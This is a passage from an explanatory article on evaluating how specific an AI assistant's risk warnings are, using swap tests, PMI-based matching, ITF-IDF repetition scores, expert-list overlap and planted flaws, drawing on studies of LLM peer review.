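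Woodrow and Piech tested the method on three datasets in which many people had answered the same questions, so the true probabilities were known. In the first, people gave the first word that came to mind after a cue such as "shove". In the second, they labelled the emotions in Reddit comments, and in the third, they judged whether one sentence followed from or contradicted another. The researchers measured success by *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the model puts the pairs in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one.

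With Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, the OTHER option raised the correlation for P(answer given question) from 0.21 to 0.45 on the word associations, where the list covered a tiny fraction of the 10,469 possible answers. On the emotions, with 28 possible labels, it rose from 0.22 to 0.27. On the sentence pairs it stayed at 0.80, because the list already included all three possible labels.

For PMI itself, the best correlations were 0.71 on the words, 0.58 on the emotions and 0.78 on the sentence pairs, where three methods tied. OTHER made no clear difference to these results. The main obstacle was the *base rate*, the P(risk) term in the formula. For "push", the model has to estimate how often people say "push" across all the cues in this experiment, without access to those figures. When Woodrow and Piech replaced the model's estimates with the real frequencies, PromptNCE's correlation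 rose from 0.70 to 0.88 on the words and from 0.57 to 0.65 on the emotions.

Asking a model the same question again and averaging its answers doesn't help much, because it tends to make the same errors each time. Woodrow and Piech gave GPT-5.2 the same 50 word pairs ten times, asking directly for P(answer given question). The ten rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 with one another but only 0.43 with the human data. Averaging the rankings raised the correlation with the human data only to 0.44.

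A researcher can measure the base rate of a common risk, rather than guess it, by running the assistant on several thousand plans and counting how often it names each risk, after grouping different wordings such as "costs may exceed the budget" and "you could overspend". Counting works less well for rare risks. If the closure warning appears once across all the plans when three times would have been typical, its PMI is too high by 1.10.

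Woodrow and Piech also tried their method on a problem much closer to this one. A teacher read four successive versions of each of 100 programming students' code and wrote a short summary of what the student understood. PromptNCE then measured how well this summary, and a generic one that could describe any student, matched the right student's code among other students' code. The teacher's summary scored higher in 88.0% of comparisons, and in 73.5% when the code came from a later attempt that the teacher had not seen. Without the OTHER option, the figures were 80.7% and 65.0%.

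This is good evidence that matching can separate specific text from interchangeable text, but the test used about as stark a contrast as possible. Most warnings from an assistant fall between an expert's notes and a paragraph written to fit everyone. Woodrow and Piech call the case study a proof of concept and leave the comparison of different AI-written summaries for later work.

### When the risk repeats the plan's own words

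In a swap test, the researcher removes words that identify the plan, such as "café", before moving a risk to another plan. If those words are left in, a reader choosing between a café, a wedding and a software migration will match "Costs at your second café may exceed the budget" correctly every time, because it contains the word "café". A model is at least as likely as a person to rely on such words, and a high matching score may then show only that the assistant repeated the plan's nouns.

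Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, faced the same problem with reviews of research papers. They scored a review by how well it helped a language model predict another person's review of the same paper. A review earns some credit even if it says only that the paper proposes a new machine-learning algorithm and includes no evaluation, because that information makes terms such as "loss function" more likely in the other review.

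Lu and colleagues addressed this by first showing the model a synopsis, in this case the paper's abstract, so that a review that only repeats the abstract adds nothing to the prediction. When they replaced human reviews with reviews by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the scores fell, and they fell further when the model had the abstract.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, applied the idea to PMI in a measure called GEM. For a plan and a risk, the version with a synopsis would be:

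PMI given synopsis = log P(risk given plan) − log P(risk given synopsis)

The second term is now the probability that the assistant would name this risk if it had read only the synopsis. Suppose the assistant uses the sentence about costs at "your second café" 20% of the time for this plan and 0.2% of the time across the pool, which gives an ordinary PMI of 4.61. Given only the synopsis "the user wants to open a second café in January", the assistant might use the sentence 18% of the time, and the PMI would fall to 0.11. The closure warning might have a probability of 3% given the same synopsis, so it would still have a PMI of 2.30.

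The synopsis has to be short. If it mentioned the road works, the assistant might name the closure 25% of the time from the synopsis alone, and the PMI would drop to 0.18. That score is wrong for testing whether the assistant noticed the road works in a long description, though it may be right if the researcher wants to credit only what the assistant adds to a worry the user already has.

Xu and colleagues tested the measure on 300 ICLR papers by replacing human reviews with fictitious ones that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from the abstract alone. A GPT-4o examiner that graded reviews directly scored the fictitious reviews 0.72 standard deviations higher than the human ones. GEM scored them 0.19 standard deviations lower without the synopsis and 0.57 lower with it.

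They also show that much of a good score can come from repeating what the paper already says. Reviews by Claude 3 Opus scored 25.8 without a synopsis and 11.5 with the abstract as the synopsis. The score fell to 5.9 when the synopsis also listed the strengths and weaknesses that the reviewed paper's authors had stated. Several large models beat the human reviewers on the first two measures, but the humans came first on the last. Xu and colleagues suspect that models repeat limitations the authors have already admitted, while human reviewers don't. An assistant could likewise repeat a worry that the café owner has just typed.

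GEM is not always reliable. It first uses a model to rewrite the reviews in a standard style. When Xu and colleagues changed that model from GPT-4o to Llama 3.2, adding meaningless sentences to a review raised its score. In the study of programming students, Woodrow and Piech found that a version of GEM without a synopsis scored the teacher's summary higher than the generic one in 27.3% of comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance.

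### Adapting the test to plans and risks

Robertson and Koyejo, Lu and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all compare two responses to the same source, such as two reviews of one paper. Woodrow and Piech compare a source with a response, in the student case and in their three collections of human answers. Both designs could work for plans, but they fail in different ways.

To compare responses, a researcher needs a second set of risks for the same plan. Stock caveats have little effect on the score, because they overlap almost as much between different plans and the shuffled pairs cancel them out. But if only one assistant notices the closure, it gets no credit, and if two similar models invent the same problem, both score higher. Xu and colleagues warn that when all the reference reviews come from GPT-4o, their method may unfairly rank GPT-4o first. People should therefore write at least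 some of the second set, which makes the test expensive.

Comparing a risk directly with the plan needs no second set, but it makes the leak worse. When two responses are compared, copying from the plan helps only if the other response contains the same details. When a response is compared with the plan itself, the text that shares the most information with the plan is a copy of it, so the synopsis is essential. For the yes-or-no form, the researcher can get a similar effect by shuffling risks only among plans with the same synopsis. A risk written for one person's second café is then paired with another person's plan for a second café, so the word "café" doesn't help show whether the two match.

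The instructions to the reader also need to change. Robertson and Koyejo told their critic to look for shared details, facts and entities, which are what a leaky warning contains. For plans, the reader should judge whether the *reason* for the risk depends on something in the plan. The reader also has to work with less text, because a named risk is often one sentence, while a review offers many clues. Lu and colleagues tried splitting a review into separate judgments and having a model rate whether another review contradicts or supports each one, and how strongly, on a scale from −3 to 3. A researcher could rate each risk against the plan in the same way.

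The student study suggests another safeguard, which is to compare the risks with text written later. The teacher's summaries could not copy code that the students had not yet written, so a match with that code had to rest on something the teacher had understood. For the café, the later text could be the owner's account of the first six months. This check would be slow, and it would undercount the best warnings, since an owner who was warned about the road works and delayed the opening would have no lost trade to report.

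## Can specificity be computed from the wording alone?

Swap tests and matching tests need a person or a model to judge every risk. Counting how often an assistant repeats itself takes much less work. If it gives the same warning to the café owner, a couple planning a wedding and a manager buying software, a program can find the repetition by comparing the text, without any information about cafés.

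### Word-for-word copies

The simplest method is to look for identical text. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) did this with model cards, the documents in which developers describe an AI model, its uses and its risks. They took 461,181 cards from a July 2024 snapshot of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and searched for sections on topics such as risks, limitations, bias and misuse. Only 64,116 cards (14%) had such a section, and 96% of those sections exactly matched one on another card.

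Rao and colleagues kept one card for each distinct text, which left 2,672 cards. The other 61,444 were surplus copies and make up the 96%. This figure probably understates the copying, because sections that a developer had copied and then lightly edited count as distinct. But some of the copying may be reasonable. A developer who makes a small change to someone else's model inherits most of its risks, so the original warning may still be accurate.

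Exact matching works on model cards because people paste text into them. An assistant writes new text for each reply, so it might tell the café owner that "costs may exceed the budget" and the couple that "you could overspend". A search for identical sentences would miss that both replies name the same risk.

### A formula for near-copies

*LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called ITF-IDF that also counts near-copies. It adapts TF-IDF, a formula used in search engines that gives less weight to words found in many documents. A small language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences match if their lists are similar enough. The researchers usually set the threshold at 0.5, on a scale where identical sentences score 1.

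Applied to plans and risks, each risk gets this score:

score = ln(n / O) × ln(m / R)

Here n is the number of risks the assistant names for the plan, and O is the number of those that match this risk, including the risk itself. Similarly, m is the number of plans, and R is the number of plans with a matching risk, including this plan. ITF-IDF is the mean across all plans of each plan's average risk score.

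The factor ln(n / O) penalises repetition within an answer, so it shrinks if the assistant tells the café owner about costs three times in different words. The factor ln(m / R) penalises repetition across plans, and falls to zero if every plan gets the same warning.

O and R are counts weighted by similarity. A match with a similarity of 0.6 adds 0.6, and a sentence below the threshold adds nothing.

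Suppose an assistant names four risks for each of ten users' plans. It mentions the street closure only to the café owner, but warns eight of the users about costs.

| Named risk | Plans that receive it | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closure would remove passing trade in your first quarter | 1 | 1 | ln 4 × ln 10 = 3.19 |
| Costs may exceed the budget, in identical words | 8 | 8 | ln 4 × ln 1.25 = 0.31 |
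| The same warning, reworded each time (similarity 0.6) | 8 | 5.2 | ln 4 × ln 1.92 = 0.91 |
| The same warning, reworded more heavily (similarity 0.45) | 8 | 1 | ln 4 × ln 10 = 3.19 |

Rewording the warning about costs nearly triples its score, and rewording it a little more gives it the same score as the closure. The result therefore depends heavily on the threshold and on how well the language model recognises a paraphrase. Lowering the threshold would catch more paraphrases but also match different risks on the same subject, such as the loss of passing trade and the blocked van.

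### Answers with one risk always score zero

If an assistant names a single risk, n and O are both 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the score is zero even if the risk is the street closure and no other plan received a similar one. A developer who requires at least one named risk before any endorsement will get many single-risk answers, and ITF-IDF can't be used to separate the good ones from the bad.

Long answers, by contrast, inflate the score. If the assistant named 24 different risks for each of the ten plans and never repeated one, every risk would score ln 24 × ln 10 = 7.32, compared with 3.19 in answers of four risks, although none would be any more specific. Adding plans also raises the maximum score. With 80 plans instead of ten, a risk named for only one plan, in an answer of four risks, scores 6.07.

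A simple fix is to merge duplicates within each answer, drop the factor ln(n / O), and divide ln(m / R) by ln m. A risk found in only one plan then scores 1 and a risk found in every plan scores 0, regardless of the answer's length. In the example with ten plans, the identical warning about costs scores 0.10.

### Human and model reviews of 20 papers

Du and colleagues used the measure on 20 papers about language technology, half accepted by conferences and half rejected. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus each reviewed every paper. For comparison, the researchers picked one human review of each paper at random and averaged the results of five such draws. Human reviews scored 6.04, Claude Opus 4.09, Gemini 3.82 and GPT-4 3.34. All three models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

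The ranking was the same at all four thresholds the researchers tried, but the size of the gaps varied. At a threshold of 0.99, where only nearly identical sentences match, human reviews scored 9.50 and Claude Opus 9.32. Claude therefore hardly ever repeated a sentence word for word. It made similar remarks in different words, so a search for exact copies would have missed almost all of the difference between Claude and the human reviewers.

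Some of the humans' lead may come from the design of the comparison. Many people presumably wrote the human reviews of the 20 papers, while each model reviewed all 20. One person reviewing all 20 would probably also repeat a few favourite complaints. The scores also cover whole reviews, including praise. The models called every paper well written, and their scores dropped sharply in the section on clarity.

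Experts who read the reviews sentence by sentence also found generic criticism, which supports the low scores. One model wrote that a paper's reliance on pretrained models might limit its use where such models are unavailable, an objection that would apply to most papers in the field. The experts labelled a sentence deficient if, for example, it was wrong, unsupported or unconstructive. Requests for work outside the paper's scope made up 30.49% of the deficient sentences in model reviews and 4.35% of those in human reviews.

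The same labels suggest that generic criticism does more harm to good work. In model reviews, 17.73% of sentences about accepted papers were deficient, compared with 10.14% of those about rejected papers. In human reviews, the figures were 5.26% for accepted papers and 7.40% for rejected ones. Du and colleagues suggest that the models criticised strong and weak papers in much the same way, so their criticisms were more often wrong about the strong ones. An assistant that warns everyone about costs would likewise be wrong most often about users who had budgeted carefully.

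### Why a repetitive reviewer can still pass a shuffle test

GPT-4's low score is compatible with the result of the shuffle by Liang and colleagues, who paired its reviews with the wrong papers and found that its overlap with human reviewers almost disappeared.

Suppose an assistant names four risks for each of ten plans. One is unique to that plan, and experts listed it too. The other three are stock caveats that every plan receives and no expert listed. The shuffle doesn't detect the caveats because they never match an expert's risk, so the overlap drops from 25% to zero. But ITF-IDF is only (3.19 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.80, a quarter of its maximum, because three of the four risks are the same for every plan.

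The shuffle measures whether the points an assistant shares with experts belong to the plan. ITF-IDF measures how much of everything the assistant writes recurs elsewhere, whether or not an expert would agree with it. An assistant that invented four absurd risks for each plan and never repeated one would therefore get the maximum ITF-IDF of 3.19, even though none of its risks would match the experts'.

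### Scores for newer reviewing systems

Researchers still use ITF-IDF to compare systems that review papers. In *TreeReview*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system that breaks reviewing into a tree of increasingly detailed questions, answers them from relevant passages, and combines the answers. They tested it on 80 papers against several alternatives, including MARG, in which several copies of a model divide up the work. All the systems in the table below used Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last column gives the share of a system's comments that a model judge matched to a human reviewer's comment and considered at least as specific.

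| System | ITF-IDF | Comments matched to a human's |
|---|---|---|
| MARG without its refinement stage | 5.37 | 6.02% |
| TreeReview | 4.62 | 32.10% |
| A direct request for weaknesses | 4.48 | 9.47% |
| MARG | 4.22 | 13.38% |
| The prompt from Liang and colleagues | 3.45 | 22.66% |

The system with the highest ITF-IDF had the lowest share of matched comments. Refinement more than doubled MARG's share of matches but lowered its ITF-IDF. Chang and colleagues conclude that the unrefined version gives up agreement with reviewers for diversity. The number of comments may also have raised the unrefined version's ITF-IDF, since the published match rates suggest that it wrote about three times as many per paper as TreeReview, which would raise ln(n / O).

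Chang and colleagues more recently tried a shuffle like the one in *REVIEWER2*. The BertScore similarity between a generated review and human reviews of the same paper was about 84 to 85 out of 100, and it fell by only 1.79 to 2.63 points when the human reviews were of a different paper. Nearly all of the similarity therefore did not depend on the particular paper, and the researchers moved to other measures for judging whole reviews.

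In *EGTR-Review*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a paper-reviewing system that looks up related research and ties each comment to a place in the paper. They then trained a small model to imitate it. On 329 ICLR papers, the full system scored 5.47 and the small model 5.14. TreeReview scored 4.78 when they reran it with GPT-5.1, the model their full system uses. GPT-5.1 scored 3.68 when simply asked for a review.

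These scores are on a different scale from the earlier ones because Qiu and colleagues replaced ln(n / O) with 1 / (1 + s), where s is the number of similar comments in the same review. A lone comment now gets 1 instead of 0 for this factor, which fixes the problem with short answers but changes every score. The sets of papers also differ, so TreeReview's rise from 4.62 to 4.78 doesn't show that GPT-5.1 made it more specific. Neither study included human reviewers in its ITF-IDF comparison, so these figures don't show whether the newer systems have caught up with them.

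Comparisons within one study are more informative. GPT-5.1 scored 3.68 with a plain request and 5.47 as part of the full system, so the procedure around a model strongly affects how much it repeats itself. Part of that gain could be superficial, because a comment that mentions a particular section or dataset looks less like comments on other papers, even if the underlying criticism is the same.

### Repeated topics

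One way to handle paraphrase is to compare topics instead of sentences. *Identifying Aspects in Peer Reviews* (Lu, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2025) used GPT-4o to label the topics in 1,094 reviews, such as novelty, clarity or missing comparisons, and trained a smaller model to recognise them. The study measured how much the topics of two reviews overlapped. Model-written reviews of different papers tended to cover more similar sets of topics than human-written reviews did.

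They turned this into a test for spotting a model's review among human ones. For each review, they calculated its average topic overlap with other reviews of the same paper and with reviews of different papers. If a reviewer chooses topics to suit the paper, the two averages should be far apart, so they guessed that the review with the smallest gap was the model's. When GPT-4o wrote its reviews with the prompt from Liang and colleagues, they guessed correctly for 66% of papers, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they compared the full text of the reviews instead of the topics, they guessed correctly for 47%.

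Sorting a plan's risks into a list of topics would correctly group "costs may exceed the budget" with "you could overspend". But it would also put "your budget has no line for the extractor fan, and the lease requires one" under costs. An assistant that found a different gap in every user's budget would therefore look as repetitive as one that gave every user the same caveat.

### Names, numbers and places

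Repetition can only be measured across many answers, but a specificity measure from accounting research needs just one text. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) studied the risk sections of US companies' annual reports. They used software to count the names of people, organisations and places, amounts of money, percentages, dates and times, and divided the total by the number of words.

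They found that the stock market reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk sections, and that analysts were better able to assess those companies' underlying risk. This suggests that the density of concrete details measures something useful to readers, at least in long documents. The details may not have caused the difference, since companies that write specific risk sections may also be more open in other ways.

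The measure is much less convincing for a single sentence from an assistant. Suppose the café owner has given an address and a budget:

| Named risk | Details | Words | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs may exceed the budget | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Costs at 14 Mill Lane may exceed £80,000 by January | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| The lease has no break clause | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The stock caveat is the most specific of the three by this measure because it includes the address, the amount and the date, though the user learns nothing new from them. The warning about the lease scores zero because it depends on a detail with no name or number. A model trained on human ratings of specificity might handle such sentences better, but researchers would have to check its ratings.

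### When many plans share a real risk

A repeated warning can be correct every time. If eight of the ten users have set nothing aside for overruns, a good adviser will warn all eight about costs, and each warning will score 0.31. An assistant that warned eight users at random would get the same score. The false warning about the sign-fitter's van would score higher, at 3.19, because no other plan has a sign-fitter.

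The choice of plans affects these scores, as it does in a swap test. The warning about building up regular customers scores 3.19 if the café is the only new shop among the ten plans, and 0.31 if eight of the ten are new cafés that all receive the warning. Scoring human advisers on the same plans would help, because they would also repeat the risks the plans really share.

A researcher could also use the count to decide what raters should read. An assistant that relies on stock warnings probably has only a few dozen of them, even across thousands of plans. A computer can list the most frequent warnings, and raters can read a sample of the plans that received each one to check whether it was true of them.

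## Do the named risks match those that experts identify?

An assistant that never repeats itself may still miss the risks that matter most. A researcher can check for this by comparing the risks it names with a list made by people who know the business.

The researcher gives the full plan to several experts. Each expert lists the risks alone, before seeing the assistant's answer, because someone who has read that answer may copy it or try not to repeat it. The researcher then merges the experts' lists and removes duplicates. A person or a model judge compares the merged list with the assistant's and decides which risks match in meaning. The judge shouldn't know which list came from the assistant.

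The matcher needs a rule for risks that differ in detail. For a café plan, an expert might write that the budget has no line for the extractor fan, while the assistant writes that costs may exceed the budget. A lenient matcher would pair the two and credit the assistant with something only the expert noticed. A safer rule counts a match only if the expert and the assistant give the same reason for the problem.

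### Precision and recall

Expert overlap takes two forms: *precision*, the share of the assistant's named risks that match the experts' list, and *recall*, the share of that list that the assistant names. Suppose the experts list eight risks for the café, the assistant names five, and three match:

precision = 3 / 5 = 0.60

recall = 3 / 8 = 0.375

A recall of 0.375 may be close to the human level, because experts also miss many of each other's points. To estimate that level, the researcher leaves one expert out and measures how much of the other experts' merged list that person recovers. If the expert's recall is 0.40, the assistant is near the human level. A strict comparison would score the assistant against the same shortened list and repeat the process with each expert left out in turn. The researcher also needs many plans, since a single extra match would raise the assistant's recall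 from 0.375 to 0.50.

Recall alone favors long answers. An assistant that names fifty risks will probably include most of the eight that the experts identified, but the café owner would have to search the list for them. The researcher should therefore also report precision, or require every assistant to name the same number of risks.

### Stock risks on the experts' list

A match with the experts' list doesn't show that a risk is specific to the plan, because experts list stock risks too. *Data-Driven Risk Modeling for Infrastructure Projects Using Artificial Intelligence Techniques* (2023) builds a template of common risks and compares it with *risk registers*, the lists of risks that project teams keep. The researchers expected the template to catch the common risks in the registers, but to do worse when a team used its own specific language or listed more unusual risks.

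The template is the same for every project, so its recall comes only from risks that many projects share. A researcher could make a similar template for plans, perhaps from the ten risks that experts list most often, and score it the same way as an assistant's list. If an assistant scores no higher than the template, its overlap with experts is no evidence that it used the plan's details.

A more direct correction is to subtract the overlap with experts' lists for other plans:

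corrected overlap = precision on this plan's list − average precision on other plans' lists

Suppose another group of experts has listed the risks of the bookshop plan from the swap test. The assistant's five risks for the café might then compare with the two expert lists as follows.

| Risk named for the café | On the café list? | On the bookshop list? |
|---|---|---|
| Costs may exceed the budget | Yes | Yes |
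| The new site may need months to build up regular customers | Yes | Yes |
| The closure would remove passing trade in your first quarter | Yes | No |
| You will pay rent from October but can't open until January | No | No |
| The road works will stop the sign-fitter's van from reaching the door | No | No |

Precision is 0.60 against the café list and 0.40 against the bookshop list. Subtracting the second from the first gives a corrected overlap of 0.20, which comes entirely from the closure. The lists should be about equally long, because a longer list offers more chances to match. The researcher should also apply the same subtraction to the left-out expert, who may have listed costs too.

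Like Liang and colleagues' shuffle, this correction can't distinguish the last two rows of the table. The warning about rent is true and useful and the one about the van is false, but neither matches a risk that the experts identified.

### Experts who disagree

*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026), a study of which risks apply to which uses of AI, argues that two equally informed experts can legitimately disagree about whether a risk applies. The judgment depends partly on evidence and partly on which harms the expert chooses to consider.

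Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, studied how much experts disagreed about product ideas, which are fairly close to plans. The experts scored about 300 ideas, which language models had written from patents, on qualities such as technical validity, user need and market size. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was often close to zero. It reached 0.48 for the market size of language technology ideas, but for the technical validity of materials chemistry ideas it was −0.28, which is worse than chance.

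Agreement looked better when Hirota and colleagues asked only whether two experts favoured the same ideas. They counted an idea as favoured if the expert had scored it above their own median, then divided the number of ideas both experts favoured by the number either favoured. This ratio is not corrected for chance. Two experts who each favoured half the ideas at random would get a ratio of about 0.33, so part of the improvement comes from the change of measure.

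A model usually predicted an expert's scores better after seeing that expert's earlier scores than after seeing other experts' scores. This suggests that each expert applied a fairly steady standard of their own and wasn't just careless.

The study covers scores, not lists of risks, so it can't show how much two experts' lists would overlap, but it is still a reason not to treat a merged list as the only correct answer. An accountant and a chef who read the café plan may worry about different things, and both may be right. If the researcher reports recall for each expert separately, readers can see whether the assistant covers only the accountant's worries.

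### Gaps and mistakes in the list

Even a list merged from several experts leaves a lot out. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) sorted the comments in human reviews of 3,900 machine-learning papers into 23 subcategories. On average, one reviewer covered 5.10 of them, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.23, or 40%. When the researchers scored AI comments against the human reviews, comments in subcategories that no human had covered received systematically lower scores.

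Deng and colleagues' benchmark therefore skips a subcategory if no human reviewer commented on it. In the café example, if no expert mentioned staffing, the assistant's warnings about staff would neither raise nor lower its score. This is fairer to an assistant that notices risks the experts missed, but it also lets the assistant invent staffing problems without penalty. Even if one expert made a single remark about staffing, the experts' list may lack several other valid staffing concerns.

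Human lists also contain mistakes. When two reviewers contradicted each other, or a paper's authors disputed a comment, Deng and colleagues used the *meta-review*, a summary that weighs up the reviews, to decide who was right, and dropped any comment judged wrong. Disputes with authors exposed at least one incorrect comment in 75.72% of papers. The researchers admit that the meta-review is a coarse way to settle disputes. A café plan has no meta-review, and the owner isn't a neutral judge of objections to it, so a researcher would need to pay another expert to decide.

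### Can several models replace the experts?

Since experts are expensive, a researcher might pool several models' answers into a reference list instead. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) suggests how this could go wrong. In that study, seven experts and four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) appraised 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in humans. Three of the experts answered questions about each paper.

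The researchers compared experts' and models' written answers in 75 cases, each consisting of one question about one paper. The cases drew on eight questions, one of which asked for the paper's limitations. A model judge scored how much each pair of answers overlapped. A model's answers overlapped with an expert's about as much as two experts' answers did with each other, but the models' answers overlapped considerably more with one another.

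When asked about limitations, the models tended to repeat the same set with small changes to suit each paper. The experts named different limitations that complemented each other. The models were also less likely than the experts to point out possible errors or missing information.

The models' longer answers may explain part of the pattern. They often listed several points where an expert gave one or two, so they had more opportunity to overlap. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

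If the pattern holds for plans, pooling models would add few new risks to the list. When four models all warn about costs, their agreement may look like confirmation but only reflect a shared tendency to give that warning. A new assistant with the same tendency would then score well against the pooled list, because its stock caveats would count as matches. Pooling experts works better because each one tends to add something the others left out. Models could still suggest risks for the experts to accept or reject after the experts have finished their own lists.

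### Planted flaws

A researcher can avoid the problems of an expert list by planting a flaw in a text and checking whether the assistant finds it. Nobody has to agree on the main problem, because the researcher put it there. Ariel and Laban's advice scenarios, for example, contain planted obstacles.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this method to build a test called LimitGen, described in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* They made 1,000 test cases from 500 papers on language technology, for example by removing a comparison with an established method. They told each system which aspect of the paper to examine and allowed it three attempts. GPT-4o named the right type of flaw in 52.0% of cases, and humans did so in 86.0%. MARG, the system that divides the work among several copies of a model, scored 68.1%. Looking up related papers raised GPT-4o's score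 to 64.2% and MARG's to 77.9%.

Stock criticism could do well on this measure. LimitGen has eleven types of flaw in four aspects, three of which contain at most three types each. In those three aspects, a system could name every type in its three attempts without reading the paper. Xu, Zhao and colleagues also scored comments from 0 to 5, partly on whether they addressed the particular problem. GPT-4o scored 1.34 and MARG 1.83, compared with 3.52 for humans, so the systems fell further behind when specificity counted.

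Newer models can do better, but the results depend heavily on the model and the prompt. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from typos to contradictions between a paper's abstract and its main text. They tried a one-sentence request for a referee report and a 978-line prompt that specified what to check. The table shows the share of errors each model found.

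| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports a similar effect for two other models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL. Overall, they detected 12.1% of 145 errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when asked to verify the manuscript. A café owner who asks "what do you think of my plan?" may likewise get fewer warnings than if they asked the same assistant to check the plan line by line.

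Some flaws are hard to find without outside information. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, always retrieves the papers a text cites. In astrophysics, it found 46.7% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. One of the others, the coding assistant Claude Code, also had access to the cited papers but never retrieved any. Similarly, an assistant with a search tool might never look up the council's dates for the road works.

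Zubeldia and colleagues also had every system review copies of the papers without planted errors. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, although complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Clean copies could be even more useful for plans, because they would test specificity as well as detection. The researcher could give the assistant one version of the café plan that mentions the road works and one that doesn't. A warning about lost passing trade should appear only in the first, while a stock warning about costs will probably appear in both.

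Pooling models works better for planted errors than the cancer study suggests. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) report that the best configuration caught 71.6% of errors and six models combined caught 83.3%. One possible reason is that a planted error is usually in a definite place and different models may check different places, whereas a question about limitations invites a general answer.

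But pooling also increases the number of comments. The eleven systems in Litvak's main comparison made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, counting duplicates, and Litvak didn't measure how many were wrong. The systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For instance, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers reported all their measures, and no system identified the omission. Pooled models can therefore all miss the same omission, which in a café plan might be insurance.

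A detection rate also depends on how hard the researcher makes the flaws to find. Litvak abandoned a first set of flaws because the models found nearly all of them, and cautions that the final set may not resemble the errors in real papers. A researcher who plants flaws in plans would also struggle to make them realistic, because nobody has a reliable count of what usually goes wrong when someone opens a second café.

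### Security and hazard analyses

Some studies compare models with experts on real risk assessments, which are more like plans than research papers are. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Preliminary Security Risk Analysis* (2024) tested seven human experts and two models. The experts were more accurate than the general-purpose model on every measure. The other model, which had extra training on examples of the task, beat six of the seven experts.

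A follow-up paper, *Beyond Words* (Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues, 2024), used 193 scenarios from more than 50 past analyses of critical IT systems. Two experts and several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 assessed the scenarios, and three other experts reviewed all the answers. The two experts were more accurate than the models, but the models were faster. The models that could look up laws and standards made up the least information and found risks that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

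These models are now old, and security risks are unusually well categorised. Esposito and colleagues had the models link each threat to categories defined in national law, which makes it easier to decide whether two answers match. No law defines such categories for the risks a café faces. A model trained on an organisation's past analyses may also learn which risks its analysts usually write down, and so match their lists without using much information about the specific case.

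*SAFARI* (2026) tests several frontier models on real industrial hazard analyses. Its tasks include describing hazardous events and rating their severity. The paper notes that most earlier work consists of case studies or concerns particular systems. Collections of such analyses could eventually provide the large sets of expert risk lists that everyday plans lack.

### Valid risks that every expert missed

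The strictest way to use an expert list is to count every risk that isn't on it as an error, even a real risk that the experts missed. In the café example, the experts overlooked the rent due before the opening, so the assistant's warning about it counts as an error, just like the false warning about the van.

LimitGen shows that measuring overlap with human reviewers can distort a comparison between systems that write different numbers of comments. In the part of its test that used real conference reviews, MARG overlapped slightly less with the human reviewers' comments than GPT-4o did (15.2% against 15.9%) because it wrote more comments. Yet human raters judged MARG's comments to be, on average, more faithful to the paper, sounder and more important.

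The usual remedy is to have experts judge the unmatched risks afterwards. If they accept the warning about rent and reject the one about the van, precision rises from 3/5 to 4/5, or 0.80. If the researcher also adds the rent risk to the experts' list, the list has nine risks and recall becomes 4/9, or 0.44. The risks they judge should include some that only one expert named, with no labels showing who named each risk, so that the judges can't favor their colleagues over the assistant.

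Xu, Zhao and colleagues had raters first score each comment without seeing what the conference reviewers had written, so a good point could get a high score even if no reviewer had made it. The raters then read the reviewers' comments and could adjust their scores if they had overlooked something.

In the cancer study, counting every unmatched point as an error would have been badly wrong. In 62 of the 75 question instances, GPT-5 added information that none of the three experts had given, and a manual check found that the paper supported it every time. GPT-5 Nano added such information in 69 instances, 7 of which involved an invention or distortion. The paper could support an addition that wasn't important, however, and many of the additions were simply extra details about methods.

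Asking experts to judge the unmatched risks also doesn't remove the need to correct for stock risks, because an expert asked whether costs may exceed the budget will nearly always say yes.

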